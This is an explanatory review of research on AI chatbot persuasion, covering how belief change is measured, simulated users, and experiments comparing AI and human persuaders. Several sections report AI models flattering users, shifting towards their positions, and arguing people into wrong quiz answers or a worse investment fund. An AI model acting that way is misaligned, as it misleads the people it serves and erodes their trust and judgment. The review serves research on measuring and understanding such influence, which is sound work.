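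| Condition | Change in people's ratings | Change in the AI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | 0.75 | 0 |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The paper reports its analysed sample as 259 people, but its three groups add up to 249.

Debating with the chatbot changed people's opinions about as much as reading a statement did, with no significant difference for either version. The researchers conclude more broadly that opinions barely shifted, but the comparison doesn't support this. Every group read arguments against its own view, so there is no measure of how much ratings would have varied without any persuasion. The figures also include movement away from the chatbot's side as change.

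The chatbot's movement is clearer. In 44 of the 84 standard debates, the two sides ended closer together mainly because the chatbot moved, compared with 22 in which the person moved more. This is partly because the chatbot's instructions allowed it to "evolve" its stance in response to compelling points. A chatbot instructed to hold its position would presumably concede less.

Other models also shift towards users' positions. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) used a language model to judge the positions of ten chatbots after each of five turns, in 300 conversations with three user personas. In 44% of the conversations, the chatbot's position didn't match the persona's at first but did by the end.

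A user who agrees with the assistant has not necessarily been persuaded, because the assistant may have changed its own position. Suppose a library's AI assistant tries to talk Omar out of joining a choir by warning him that weekly rehearsals take up a lot of time. Omar replies that he has just moved to town and knows nobody. The assistant concedes that the choir could be well worth the time for a newcomer, and Omar writes, "Exactly, I agree." Someone labelling whether he agrees with the persuader would record a success, although only the assistant has changed its position. A label should therefore describe the user's position on the topic, which here is whether to join the choir.

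*Beyond One-Way Influence* looked for the turn at which a user shifted by having GPT-4.1 compare each of the user's messages with their next one. GPT-4.1 labelled the later message as agreeing more with the motion under debate, disagreeing more or showing no change. The user's written opinions before and after the debate counted as the first and last messages. GPT-4.1 labelled the chatbot's replies in the same way. In a check of 25 conversations, its labels matched a human reader's about 90% of the time.

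The chatbot's share of labelled changes fell by about 1.1 percentage points per turn (a slope of −0.011), compared with 1.6 points for people (−0.016), so the chatbot kept changing its position for longer.

### When users leave early

The slopes may partly reflect who was still talking at each turn. People could stop once they had met the minimum requirements, while some went on for more than 20 turns. Suppose 100 people start a debate. Half are flexible, with a 40% chance of changing position at each turn, and half are firm, with a 10% chance. The rate of change is 25% at first. If 40 of the flexible people leave after turn 5, the rate among the remaining 60 falls to (10 × 0.40 + 50 × 0.10) / 60 = 15%, even though nobody has become less flexible.

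Early departures can also create the opposite pattern, a rising rate, if people with firm views get bored and leave. In a sales conversation, for example, unwilling customers may hang up, which makes the average attitude of those who remain look more favourable at every turn.

Researchers can check whether departures explain a falling rate of change by reporting how many people remain at each turn and by following the same people throughout. If the rate also falls among people who all stayed for at least 15 turns, departures can't explain the fall over those turns. However, people who stay that long may be unusual, so their curve may not apply to everyone else.

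### Predicting people's ratings from the transcript

Finding a shift in the text helps measure persuasion only if the text reflects what the person believes. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Hidden Puppet Master* with 1,035 people from the United States and Britain. Each person chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Before and after the conversation, they rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

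The study had six conditions. GPT-4o had a hidden aim that was harmful to the user, a hidden aim that was helpful, or no hidden aim, and in each case it either had a profile of the user or didn't.

Four language models then read each transcript, along with the statement and the person's first rating, and predicted the second rating. The researchers compared the predicted change with the real one.

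| Model | Correlation with the real change | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.44 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 |

A correlation of 0.46 means that GPT-4o's predictions accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how far people moved. People's ratings changed by 15.7 points on average, so predicting no change for everybody would have given an average error of the same size. GPT-4o's average error was only slightly smaller, and Llama's and Gemini's were larger.

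The first rating may also explain much of the correlations. Someone who starts at 95 can fall a long way but can hardly rise, and regression to the mean also tends to lower high ratings and raise low ones. If the two ratings have the same spread and correlate at *r*, the correlation between the first rating and the change is −√((1 − *r*)/2). For *r* = 0.7, that is −0.39. A formula that predicted a fall for people who started high and a rise for people who started low could then match DeepSeek without using the conversation. Shen and colleagues don't report the models' performance without the transcript, a comparison that would show how much the transcript helped.

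Adding details such as the person's age, income and personality raised DeepSeek's correlation to 0.42 but barely changed the other three. Accuracy also varied between conditions. GPT-4o's correlation was highest, at 0.54, when the persuader had a profile of the user and a harmful aim. Shen and colleagues suggest that this kind of persuasion is easier to recognise in the text.

Detecting manipulation is a different task from predicting belief change, since people may resist manipulation or be persuaded by an honest message. Shen and colleagues also tried prompts from earlier research designed to detect deception or manipulative tactics. Eight of the nine measures had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of people's belief changes. The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of 0.14.

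These tests concern the total change, which should be easier to predict than its timing. The ratings that Moore and colleagues collected after every message would allow a direct test of timing. A researcher could have GPT-4.1 or a probe pick a turn in each transcript, then check how often the person's rating changed most at that turn.

### Commitment language in counselling

Counselling researchers have studied for decades whether a person's words predict what they will do. In motivational interviewing, a counsellor tries to draw out a client's own reasons for changing a habit, such as drinking or drug use. In *Client Commitment Language During Motivational Interviewing Predicts Drug Use Outcomes* (2003), Amrhein, Miller and colleagues coded how strongly clients expressed commitment, desire, ability, need, readiness and reasons to change or keep their habit.

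The 84 clients fell into three groups according to how many days they stayed off drugs over the following year. Some were mostly abstinent from the start, some became so, and the rest improved little or only moderately. Amrhein and colleagues found that the strength of clients' commitment changed differently during the interview in each group. How strongly clients committed when discussing a plan for change predicted their later abstinence. Their desire, ability, need and reasons to change predicted the strength of their commitment, but commitment better predicted what they later did.

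Clients' speech sometimes revealed more than their answers to questions. Clients who had been dishonest on a checklist expressed commitment about as strongly as the group that improved least. An observer with the recording might have made a better prediction here than one with only the checklist.

Later evidence is mixed. *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* describes a study of 54 sessions with homeless adolescents in which commitment language was not associated with later drinking or drug use. The adolescents rarely said that they didn't want to change or couldn't, but these statements strongly predicted less abstinence.

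A meta-analysis summarised in *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV* found that the amount of talk in favour of change didn't predict behaviour, but its share of all talk for and against change did. More talk against change was also associated with slightly worse outcomes.

For chatbots, this is a reason to record objections as carefully as praise, and it supports Ma and colleagues' rule of carrying objections over. Nora's remark that her Thursdays are full may be a better sign of whether she will join than her later "Maybe you're right."

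Text alone may be enough to code such language. *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants' Language* randomly assigned cannabis users to one of the two formats and scored the strength of their statements. People in the computer-mediated interviews gave somewhat stronger reasons for using cannabis, but the difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

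The counselling results don't show that when a user's language becomes more committed, the chatbot has persuaded them. The clients were discussing habits they knew well with a counsellor who wanted to hear their own reasons, whereas Nora is hearing about a choir from an assistant that is trying to persuade her to join. Some clients may also have spoken more firmly because they were already determined to stop and would have stopped anyway, so the turn at which their language grew stronger may not have changed their minds.

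Using commitment language as a target could also make it less informative. An assistant rewarded whenever a user writes "I'll be there on Thursday" may learn to press for that sentence, and users may write it to end the conversation. In the charity conversations, some people promised a donation and gave nothing, and a method that looked for the turn of agreement would have found one for each of them.

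## What moves a user during the conversation

In the turn when Nora's rating rose, she learned that nobody sings alone, got an instant, friendly reply, and didn't argue with it. Any of these could have contributed to the rise. Researchers can separate such causes by randomly varying one of them among otherwise similar users. Comparing conversations that differed without such random assignment is much less reliable, because a user who is already curious about the choir will ask more questions, hear more facts and end up keener, whether or not the facts had any effect.

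### Information and speed

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports the most informative experiments on this question. In three of them, people rated one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to ten turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person to talk with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, in the active control group, an AI that discussed a neutral topic. They didn't tell people whether their partner was human.

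The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters who had each reached at least the semifinals of a leading international contest. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The effects below are differences from the control group, in points.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
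| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI's 4.6-point lead over the debaters is based on AI conversations from all three experiments. The lead was 6.0 points when the debaters were compared only with the AI in their own experiment.

Finding that AI persuades better than humans doesn't show why, because AI differs from people in many ways at once. In UBC's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), a researcher describes a comparison in which GPT-4 made more arguments than human persuaders and wrote eight sentences for every two of theirs. It also used longer words, agreed with users more often and gave practical help, such as recommending vegan brands.

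In the second debater experiment, 43 debaters returned and spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their earlier conversations. The researchers also created a limited AI that had to reply about as slowly and briefly as the debaters had.

| | Coached debaters | Limited AI | Unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 59 | 55 | 294 |
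| Seconds per reply | 110 | 92 | Under 1 |
| Turns per conversation | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | About 5 | About 12 | About 37 |
| Lead over coached debaters, in points | – | 0.0 | 4.1 |

Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a rise of 54%, and the debaters' claim count is estimated from those figures. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance.

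Limiting the AI removed its entire lead. Users were randomly assigned to the limited version, so this is experimental evidence that an AI's throughput, the amount it writes in a given time, affects how much it persuades. But the limit changed several things at once. Users of the limited AI read less than a fifth as much text and waited a minute and a half for each reply, long enough to think of objections or lose interest. They also enjoyed the conversation less and found their partner more humanlike. Testing one AI that writes long messages slowly and another that writes short ones instantly would help separate these effects.

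The researchers think the number of claims matters most. Under the limit, users' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with humans and some with various AI models, the average number of claims also closely tracked the average persuasive effect, accounting for 89% of the variation between groups in a linear fit (R² = 0.89).

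That second finding is a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign the number of claims at random. Groups with more claims also had longer messages and often faster replies. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words when both were analysed together, but a persuader that makes many claims may also choose better ones. An R² for group averages also doesn't show how well claims predict the change in any one user, since averaging removes most of the differences between individuals.

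The table gives reason to doubt that the number of claims fully explains persuasion. The researchers related persuasion to the logarithm of the claim count, so each doubling should add the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings and came with 4.2 points more persuasion, or roughly 2.6 points per doubling. At that rate, the limited AI should have beaten the coached debaters by more than 3 points, because it made over twice as many claims. They tied, with a margin of error under 2 points, so the debaters apparently made up for having fewer claims in some other way.

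The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well (R² = 0.75) than the total number of claims (R² = 0.89). The researchers take this to mean that the number of claims matters whether or not they are true. The difference is weak evidence because there were only 13 groups, but another result is consistent with their interpretation. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with users' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

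Accuracy can still matter by limiting the claims a persuader can make. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, the instruction to be accurate weakened only the case for a theory, presumably because fewer facts supported that side.

Other randomised experiments also provide evidence that facts help. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed models to rely on facts in their political experiments, while *Just the Facts* instructed them to avoid facts. Scientific American likewise reports that chatbots arguing for a presidential candidate were less persuasive when they didn't use evidence. These instructions may also have changed the models' tone, but together with the results from the limited AI, they make a good case that information is a large part of what moves users.

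Giving people more information may not change what they decide. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) compared the donations of people who talked to an AI adviser, talked to a human adviser or received no advice. The AI advisers shared more facts, and people found them more convincing, but donations didn't differ between the groups. The effects could have cancelled out, though, if the advisers encouraged some people to give and others to keep their money.

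### How long the conversation lasts

A persuader that keeps people talking has more chances to persuade them. But comparing users who had long conversations with users who had short ones can be misleading, because users often decide for themselves when to stop, and their reasons can be related to how much their attitudes have already changed.

Suppose 100 people talk to the library's assistant about the choir, and can leave after the second turn. Fifty have free evenings and 50 don't. The first two turns raise the free users' ratings by 12 points and the busy users' by 2, and later turns have no effect. If the free users stay for eight turns to ask about parking and concert dates while the busy users leave after two, long conversations will show an average gain of 12 points and short ones a gain of 2, so the six extra turns will appear to have added 10 points.

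The bias can also go the other way. If convinced users leave early to sign up and doubters stay to argue, short conversations will look more persuasive. Adjusting for users' first ratings wouldn't solve the problem, because a user with plenty of time and a busy user might both start at 30.

People in the debater experiments could also leave after the second turn, so the AI might have won by holding their attention for longer. This is unlikely, because the limited AI's conversations lasted almost as long as the unlimited AI's (an average of 6.4 turns compared with 6.5), yet it persuaded people by about 4 points less. This comparison includes everyone, however long they stayed, so it doesn't have the bias in the choir example. Lack of time can't easily explain the difference either, because the limited AI's users spent nearly ten minutes just waiting for its replies.

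The unlimited AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation and the limited one about 350 (words per message multiplied by turns). The limited AI still had about 70% of the effect (9.7 points against roughly 13.8) with less than a fifth of the text. Extra text seems to bring diminishing returns, which may partly explain why studies disagree about whether a conversation persuades more than a single message. Hackenburg and colleagues found that it did, while Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, describes research in which long exchanges with a bot worked no better than one basic argument.

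None of this establishes how much an additional turn changes a user's attitude. The coached debaters were as persuasive as the limited AI in 1.7 fewer turns, which hints that the number of turns matters little in itself, but the two persuaders also differed in other ways. Researchers could measure the effect by ending each conversation after a randomly chosen number of turns, so that neither the user nor the persuader decided its length.

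### Arguing back

How much a conversation persuades also depends on what the user does with the arguments. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a series of experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Each participant's partner was a language model that always argued against the participant's view. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant.

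People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less openly and gave fewer reasons for their own view than people who thought they were talking to a person. They also used fewer negations and fewer words such as "but" and "however", and the model persuaded them more.

Tomaino's explanation is that arguing strengthens people's beliefs by making them think of further reasons for them, but people see little point in arguing with an AI because they assume it can't change its mind. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many described its position as hard-coded. Customers seem to assume the same. In three experiments reported in *Negotiating Dissatisfactory Outcomes* (2025), people were more likely to turn to a human to get an unfavourable decision changed if an AI had made it than if a human had.

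The assumption is often wrong. In the debates in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, GPT-4o changed its position more than its users changed theirs.

Because the researchers assigned the labels, the belief that the partner was an AI must have caused both the weaker resistance and the greater persuasion, but this doesn't show that one led to the other. People might see an AI as neutral and therefore argue less and accept more. Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* (2025) reports that people were more open to opposing arguments attributed to AI and considered AI more objective.

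Three variations on the experiment favour Tomaino's explanation. The AI label's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded. It also shrank when they asked participants to persuade their partner, and it disappeared when participants read a one-way message. If the advantage came from the AI seeming neutral, it should have survived in the one-way message. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) also describes an experiment on one-way messages, with over 1,500 Americans, in which policy messages were equally persuasive whether the label named an AI or a human expert.

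The label doesn't always make a difference in conversation, though. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* covers an experiment by Boissin and colleagues in which an AI argued against the unfounded beliefs of 955 people. The AI lowered belief by similar amounts whether the researchers described it as an AI tool or a human expert. This may be compatible with Tomaino's results, because people who would argue with another participant may hesitate to argue with an expert.

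People's own guesses about whether they are talking to an AI are harder to interpret. Reason describes debates with GPT-4 and with humans in which people agreed more with their opponent if they believed it was an AI. The researchers speculate that losing to a machine hurts people's pride less. But an unusually well-informed argument might both change a person's mind and make them suspect that an AI wrote it.

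Resistance might also help explain why limiting the AI in the debater experiments reduced persuasion. People found the slower, briefer version more humanlike, and if they argue more with partners who seem human, this version may have provoked more counterarguments. The long delays would also have made counterarguing easier. The researchers suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less opportunity to evaluate and answer each claim. Counting users' objections under both versions would help test this explanation, although the evidence would be correlational, as it is for the count of the AI's claims.

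### Agreement and distrust

In most persuasion experiments, the AI argues against what the user thinks, whereas everyday chatbots often agree with their users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a flattering AI made people surer that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to apologise or take other steps to resolve it. An AI can therefore also change users' attitudes by strengthening the views they already hold.

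Participants also trusted the flattering AI more and preferred it. Some people probably trust an AI less when it disagrees with them, especially about their own conduct, but it may still persuade them. In the debater experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed the AI's position supported it by the end, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. The percentages don't subtract switching in the control group, so they include some people who would have switched without any persuasion, but this can't explain why the AI's figure is higher. The debates concerned policy proposals, in which people have less personally at stake than in a quarrel with a friend.

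Telling users about a persuader's motives may do little to reduce its influence. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly worse. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and a chatbot promoting the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points. The chatbots were just as influential when the researchers presented them as a bank's and disclosed that the bank had an interest in the choice. Human advisers with a financial incentive to persuade had a smaller effect.

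### After the AI argues for a wrong answer

Seeing an AI get something wrong may make people more wary than a disclosure does. In the first experiment of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. Of these, 354 could chat about each question with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 354 could chat with a human persuader, and 180 worked alone. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they were promoting.

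When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Liu and colleagues call this rate compliance, but a persuader with no influence would still score about 50%, because each was randomly assigned one of two answers to argue for. Claude's influence was therefore closer to 17 percentage points, and the humans' closer to 10.

Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the humans, and used more absolute words, such as "completely". In a statistical analysis, they accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's lead. But confident wording may not be a general explanation, because the AI in the debater experiments used fewer absolute words than its human rivals and was still more persuasive. Neither study varied the wording at random.

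Claude's lead over the human persuaders began at about 13 points on the first question of the quiz and fell by about 1 point per question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. The human persuaders were as effective at the end as at the beginning. In a second experiment, compliance with another model, DeepSeek v3, also fell, by about 0.8 points per question.

Compliance fell mostly when the models argued for wrong answers. In those cases, compliance with Claude dropped by 1.58 points per question, compared with 0.45 points when it argued for right answers, and the smaller drop could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues looked for quiz takers who had apparently noticed that the AI was wrong, meaning they remained at least 80% confident of the right answer while it argued for the wrong one. The table shows how often quiz takers complied before and after this happened.

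| Persuader | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.6% | 60.5% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 67.0% | 57.4% |
| Humans | 60.0% | 59.1% |

People seem to have learned to discount the AI after spotting a wrong answer from it, but not to discount a human after the same experience. However, these analyses were exploratory, and who spotted the AI's wrong answers wasn't random. Knowledgeable people spot wrong answers early and are harder to persuade throughout. If the percentages pool answers from different people, the "after" column will contain more answers from knowledgeable people, and compliance will seem to fall even if nobody learned anything. The figures for human persuaders count against this explanation, since the same bias should have lowered compliance with them too.

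People may also have tired of the models' style. Liu and colleagues had a later Claude model count repetitive rhetorical features in each conversation, and it found 5.3 for Claude, 5.7 for DeepSeek and 3.1 for the humans. A pattern that readers recognise as a sales technique may stop working even if every claim is true. But tiring of the style wouldn't easily explain why compliance fell mainly for wrong answers.

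Each quiz question was on a new subject, so the results are about trust in a persuader rather than a changing attitude towards one target. Suppose the assistant told Nora that places in the choir were going fast, and she goes and finds half the chairs empty. She may still like the choir, but the assistant will probably find it harder to persuade her to try the library's book club.

Liu and colleagues' data could provide stronger evidence that bad experiences cause this kind of distrust. The persuader was randomly assigned to argue for a right or wrong answer on each question, so some quiz takers faced four or five wrong arguments in the first half of the quiz, while others faced one or none. These groups should have been equally knowledgeable on average at the start. If the first group complied less in the second half, the wrong arguments would be the likely cause, and we wouldn't have to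 guess who had noticed them.

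## Using simulated users to trace attitude change

Once Nora learns that nobody in the choir sings alone, a researcher can't return her to a rating of 30 and try a different persuader on her. A simulated user, which is a language model or other program playing the person being persuaded, can restart from the same rating any number of times.

Simulated users are also cheaper and faster than people. Moore and colleagues used them to compare six persuaders, with 405 conversations for each. They paid human participants $2.50 for a text conversation of about nine minutes, so the same comparison with people would have cost about $6,000 and taken 375 hours of participants' time. That is affordable for a single study, but the costs add up for a developer that wants to test every new version of a model.

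Some kinds of persuasion are also too harmful to try on people. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, compare nine automated tests of persuasion. In one of them, MakeMePay, the model plays a con artist who tries to get up to $100 from another language model, so nobody loses money.

The simplest simulated user reports its attitude much as a person would. In the plain version Moore and colleagues tested, a language model receives the proposition, its starting level of agreement and the conversation so far. After each message from the persuader, it writes a reply and then states its "current internal agreement" as a number between 0 and 1. These numbers form its attitude trajectory.

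The plain simulated user writes its reply and then immediately its rating, so the rating may just be a number that fits the reply. If the model has just written something polite and encouraging, it may report more agreement to be consistent with it.

### A curve drawn by a judge

Other researchers have a second model judge the simulated user's attitude. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which language models try to influence simulated clients, each with a profile covering traits such as occupation, personality and way of speaking. In one experiment, five models each argued against clients' opinions for six turns. A judge model scored the persuasion from 1 to 9 at each turn, reading only the conversation up to that point. The stronger persuaders' scores kept rising, while the weaker ones' levelled off earlier.

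These curves show how far a judge thinks the client has moved, rather than the client's attitude itself. A score of 5 means the client leans more towards the persuader's opinion than before, and 9 means complete acceptance. Clients who haven't moved and clients who have become more hostile both score 1, so the curves can't show an argument backfiring.

The judge can also overstate attitude change. Han and colleagues present as a success one conversation about whether political protests worsen social division. The client concedes that protests may work behind the scenes, but ends by repeating the original opinion that they fuel polarisation.

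The height of the curves depends on how stubborn the researchers made the clients. Han and colleagues found language models "overly easy to influence", so they added a line to each profile in these debates telling the client to hold its position firmly. This makes their conclusion that current models struggle to persuade realistic clients hard to interpret.

Han and colleagues tested the judge on real online debates in which the person who posted an opinion had confirmed whether a reply changed it. The judge scored 0.96 at distinguishing successful conversations from unsuccessful ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers replaced each poster's last message with one written by a simulated client, the score fell to 0.67, or 0.61 if the client had no profile. The judge could detect from people's own words whether they had been persuaded, but the simulated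 clients often reacted differently from the people they replaced.

In another check, five people had 50 conversations with a persuader, and simulated clients with the same profiles discussed the same topics with it. The average persuasion scores were close, at 4.94 for people and 4.77 for simulated clients. The correlation between paired conversations was only 0.45, so the simulation matched the average much better than it matched individuals. The same model, DeepSeek-v3.2, played the clients and judged them, which may have made the judge more likely to accept their replies as natural.

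### A simulated user with explicit beliefs

Moore and colleagues built a simulated user that stores its beliefs separately from its replies. It uses a Bayesian network, a set of statements joined by arrows, with probabilities for how the truth of one affects the next. In the network for "Social media are making people stupid", one supporting belief is that constant scrolling shortens attention spans.

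The researchers used one language model to propose four such beliefs for each proposition and a second to estimate how likely a randomly chosen American adult would be to hold each combination of them. They fitted the network to these estimates, so the connections between beliefs are based on model output rather than survey data.

After each message from the persuader, the simulated user goes through three steps:

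1. A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, splits the message into at most five separate claims. It records which beliefs each claim concerns, whether it helps the persuader's case, and how much it appeals to logic, emotion or the speaker's authority.
2. The program updates the probabilities in the network.
3. GPT-5.4 mini writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs, without stating any numbers.

For claim *a* and belief *n*, the second step uses these equations:

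*f* = (φₐ / 3) × *r*

*u* = 2(*p* − 0.5)

Here *r* is the claim's relevance to the belief, from 0 to 1, and *p* is how strongly it supports the persuader's case, with 0.5 as neutral. φₐ is the claim's force, weighted by the kinds of appeal it makes. Some simulated users respond only to logic, some only to emotion and some only to authority. The paper's appendix gives no formula for φₐ, but the division by 3 suggests that its maximum is 3, one for each kind of appeal.

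The program then calculates a multiplier:

- if *u* is positive, the multiplier is 1 + *fu*;
- if *u* is negative, it is 1 / (1 + *f*|*u*|);
- if *u* is zero, it is 1.

It multiplies the probability of every combination in which the belief is true by this number, then rescales the probabilities of all combinations to add up to 1.

Suppose a simulated Nora has one supporting belief, that nobody in the choir sings alone, and thinks it 40% likely. She gives the statement that she should join a 60% probability if this belief is true and 20% if it is false. The assistant tells her that nobody sings alone, and the program assigns this claim φ = 2, *r* = 0.75 and *p* = 0.9. Then *f* = 0.5, *u* = 0.8 and the multiplier is 1.4.

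| Nobody sings alone | Nora should join | Before | Multiplied | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.24 | 0.336 | 0.290 |
| True | False | 0.16 | 0.224 | 0.193 |
| False | True | 0.12 | 0.120 | 0.103 |
| False | False | 0.48 | 0.480 | 0.414 |
| | **Total** | 1.00 | 1.160 | 1.000 |

Her belief that nobody sings alone rises from 40% to 48%. Her agreement that she should join, the sum of the two rows where she should join, rises from 36% to 39%. The claim never mentioned joining, but it raised her agreement by strengthening her belief that nobody sings alone.

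If φ cannot exceed 3, the multiplier cannot exceed 2, so one claim can at most double the odds of a belief. But the real Nora could go from 40% to near certainty if she trusted the assistant on this point.

### Tests of the Bayesian user

Moore and colleagues compared the Bayesian user with the plain language model and with another version that was also told the related beliefs and how they were connected. The table gives the results for beliefs, in points on a 0–100 scale.

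| Test | Bayesian user | Plain model | Plain model given the beliefs | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, scored by a judge model | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 80.0 |
| Extra movement when the persuader only repeats the claim | −6.9 | +7.6 | +9.8 | Not tested |
| Gap between arguing for and against | 7.7 | 15.4 | 23.6 | Not tested |
| Error in predicting real people's final beliefs | 14.29 | 14.54 | 14.50 | 15.07 |

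In the first test, GPT-5.4 read 50 conversations of each kind, along with the ratings from each turn, and scored how human the persuadee seemed. GPT-5.4 mini, a model from the same family, writes the Bayesian user's replies, so GPT-5.4 may rate those replies as more human than other readers would. This could help explain why the Bayesian user scored as high as real people. It is less likely to explain why the Bayesian user scored higher than the plain models, because those probably also ran on GPT-5.4 mini.

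In the second test, the persuader gave no reasons and wrote only that the proposition was true, or that it was false, every turn. This moved both plain models more than GPT-5's arguments did. One model began with 2.7% agreement that governments should have the right to censor the internet. Its agreement was 3% after GPT-5's arguments but 92% after the repeated statements, even though the persuader repeating them was arguing against censorship. Judged only by the size of the change, repetition would seem to be a very powerful technique.

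The Bayesian user resisted repetition largely by design. Its instructions for scoring appeals to logic exclude bare assertions, and an assertion like this also contains little emotion or authority. If φ is close to 0, the multiplier is close to 1 and the beliefs barely change. Repetition might affect people more, since Zajonc found that repeated exposure alone makes people like things more.

The third test compared a user who started with low agreement and heard arguments for the proposition with one who started equally high and heard arguments against it. The plain model given the related beliefs went from 1% to 93% agreement that felons should regain the right to vote, but stayed at 99% when the persuader argued the other way. The gap between the two shifts was smaller for the Bayesian user, again partly because its equations make equally strong claims on opposite sides cancel exactly.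 Moore and colleagues treat a smaller gap as better, but the test didn't include real people, who may also find one side of an issue easier to accept.

Only the last test compares the simulators directly with what people reported. It used the participants who had discussed social media and rated the related beliefs. Each simulator started from a participant's beliefs and went through a new conversation. The researchers then compared where it ended with the outcomes of people who had started from similar beliefs. The three simulators' errors differed by only a quarter of a point, and Moore and colleagues call the result a pilot signal.

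All three simulators also had slightly lower error than the comparison between people. Lower error alone doesn't make them better models of people, because a simulator can keep its average error low by always giving a middling answer. If all users end between 30 and 70, guessing 50 every time is never off by more than 20 points, but it doesn't reproduce how anyone reacted to the arguments.

The error combines final beliefs with the total change in related beliefs, so it doesn't test how beliefs change during the conversation. The main evidence that the Bayesian user changes its mind over time as people do is therefore the judge's score. None of the four tests checks whether the Bayesian user's beliefs jump early and then move partway back, as Moore and colleagues found among some of their human participants.

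The ranking of the persuaders also depended on the simulator. The persuader that only repeated the claim came second of six against the plain model, first against the plain model that knew the related beliefs, and last against the Bayesian user. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked much less persuasive against the Bayesian user than against the other two simulated users. The ranking of the serious persuaders is therefore doubtful until they have also been tested on people.

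### People and models reading the same comments

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between simulated and real attitude changes. In the study, 391 people in the United Kingdom rated one statement on each of three topics: a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. They rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) before and after reading three Reddit comments, which produced 1,173 pairs of ratings.

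Six language models then simulated every participant. For each topic, each model received the participant's first rating, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and personality scores, along with the same three comments. It used these to predict the second rating.

For five of the six models, the researchers found no significant overall bias towards agreement or disagreement. But individual predictions were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 of a step. Each step is a quarter of the scale's range, so these errors equal 16 to 23 points on a 0–100 scale. Errors on some topics cancelled out errors on others, so a model that looked unbiased overall could still be biased on a particular issue.

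The models made several kinds of mistake:

- They generally predicted too many neutral ratings and too few strong ones.
- They changed their ratings more often than people did, but usually by less.
- Their rankings of which comments were most convincing had almost no relation to the participants' rankings, with average correlations between −0.04 and 0.02.

Frequent small changes in a simulated user's ratings would be a particular problem in a trajectory. If a person's rating goes from 30 to 60 after one argument and then stays there, the simulated user's might rise by a few points every turn, showing a steady climb instead of an early jump.

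The models' predictions also depended heavily on each person's first rating. When Pohl and colleagues withheld the real first ratings, the models failed to infer them from demographics and personality, and all six made systematic errors in predicting the second ratings. Even with the real first ratings, adding demographic and personality details did not consistently improve the predictions. A simulated user described only as a 42-year-old nurse who enjoys meeting people is therefore a poor substitute for Nora, because the description leaves out what she initially thinks of the choir.

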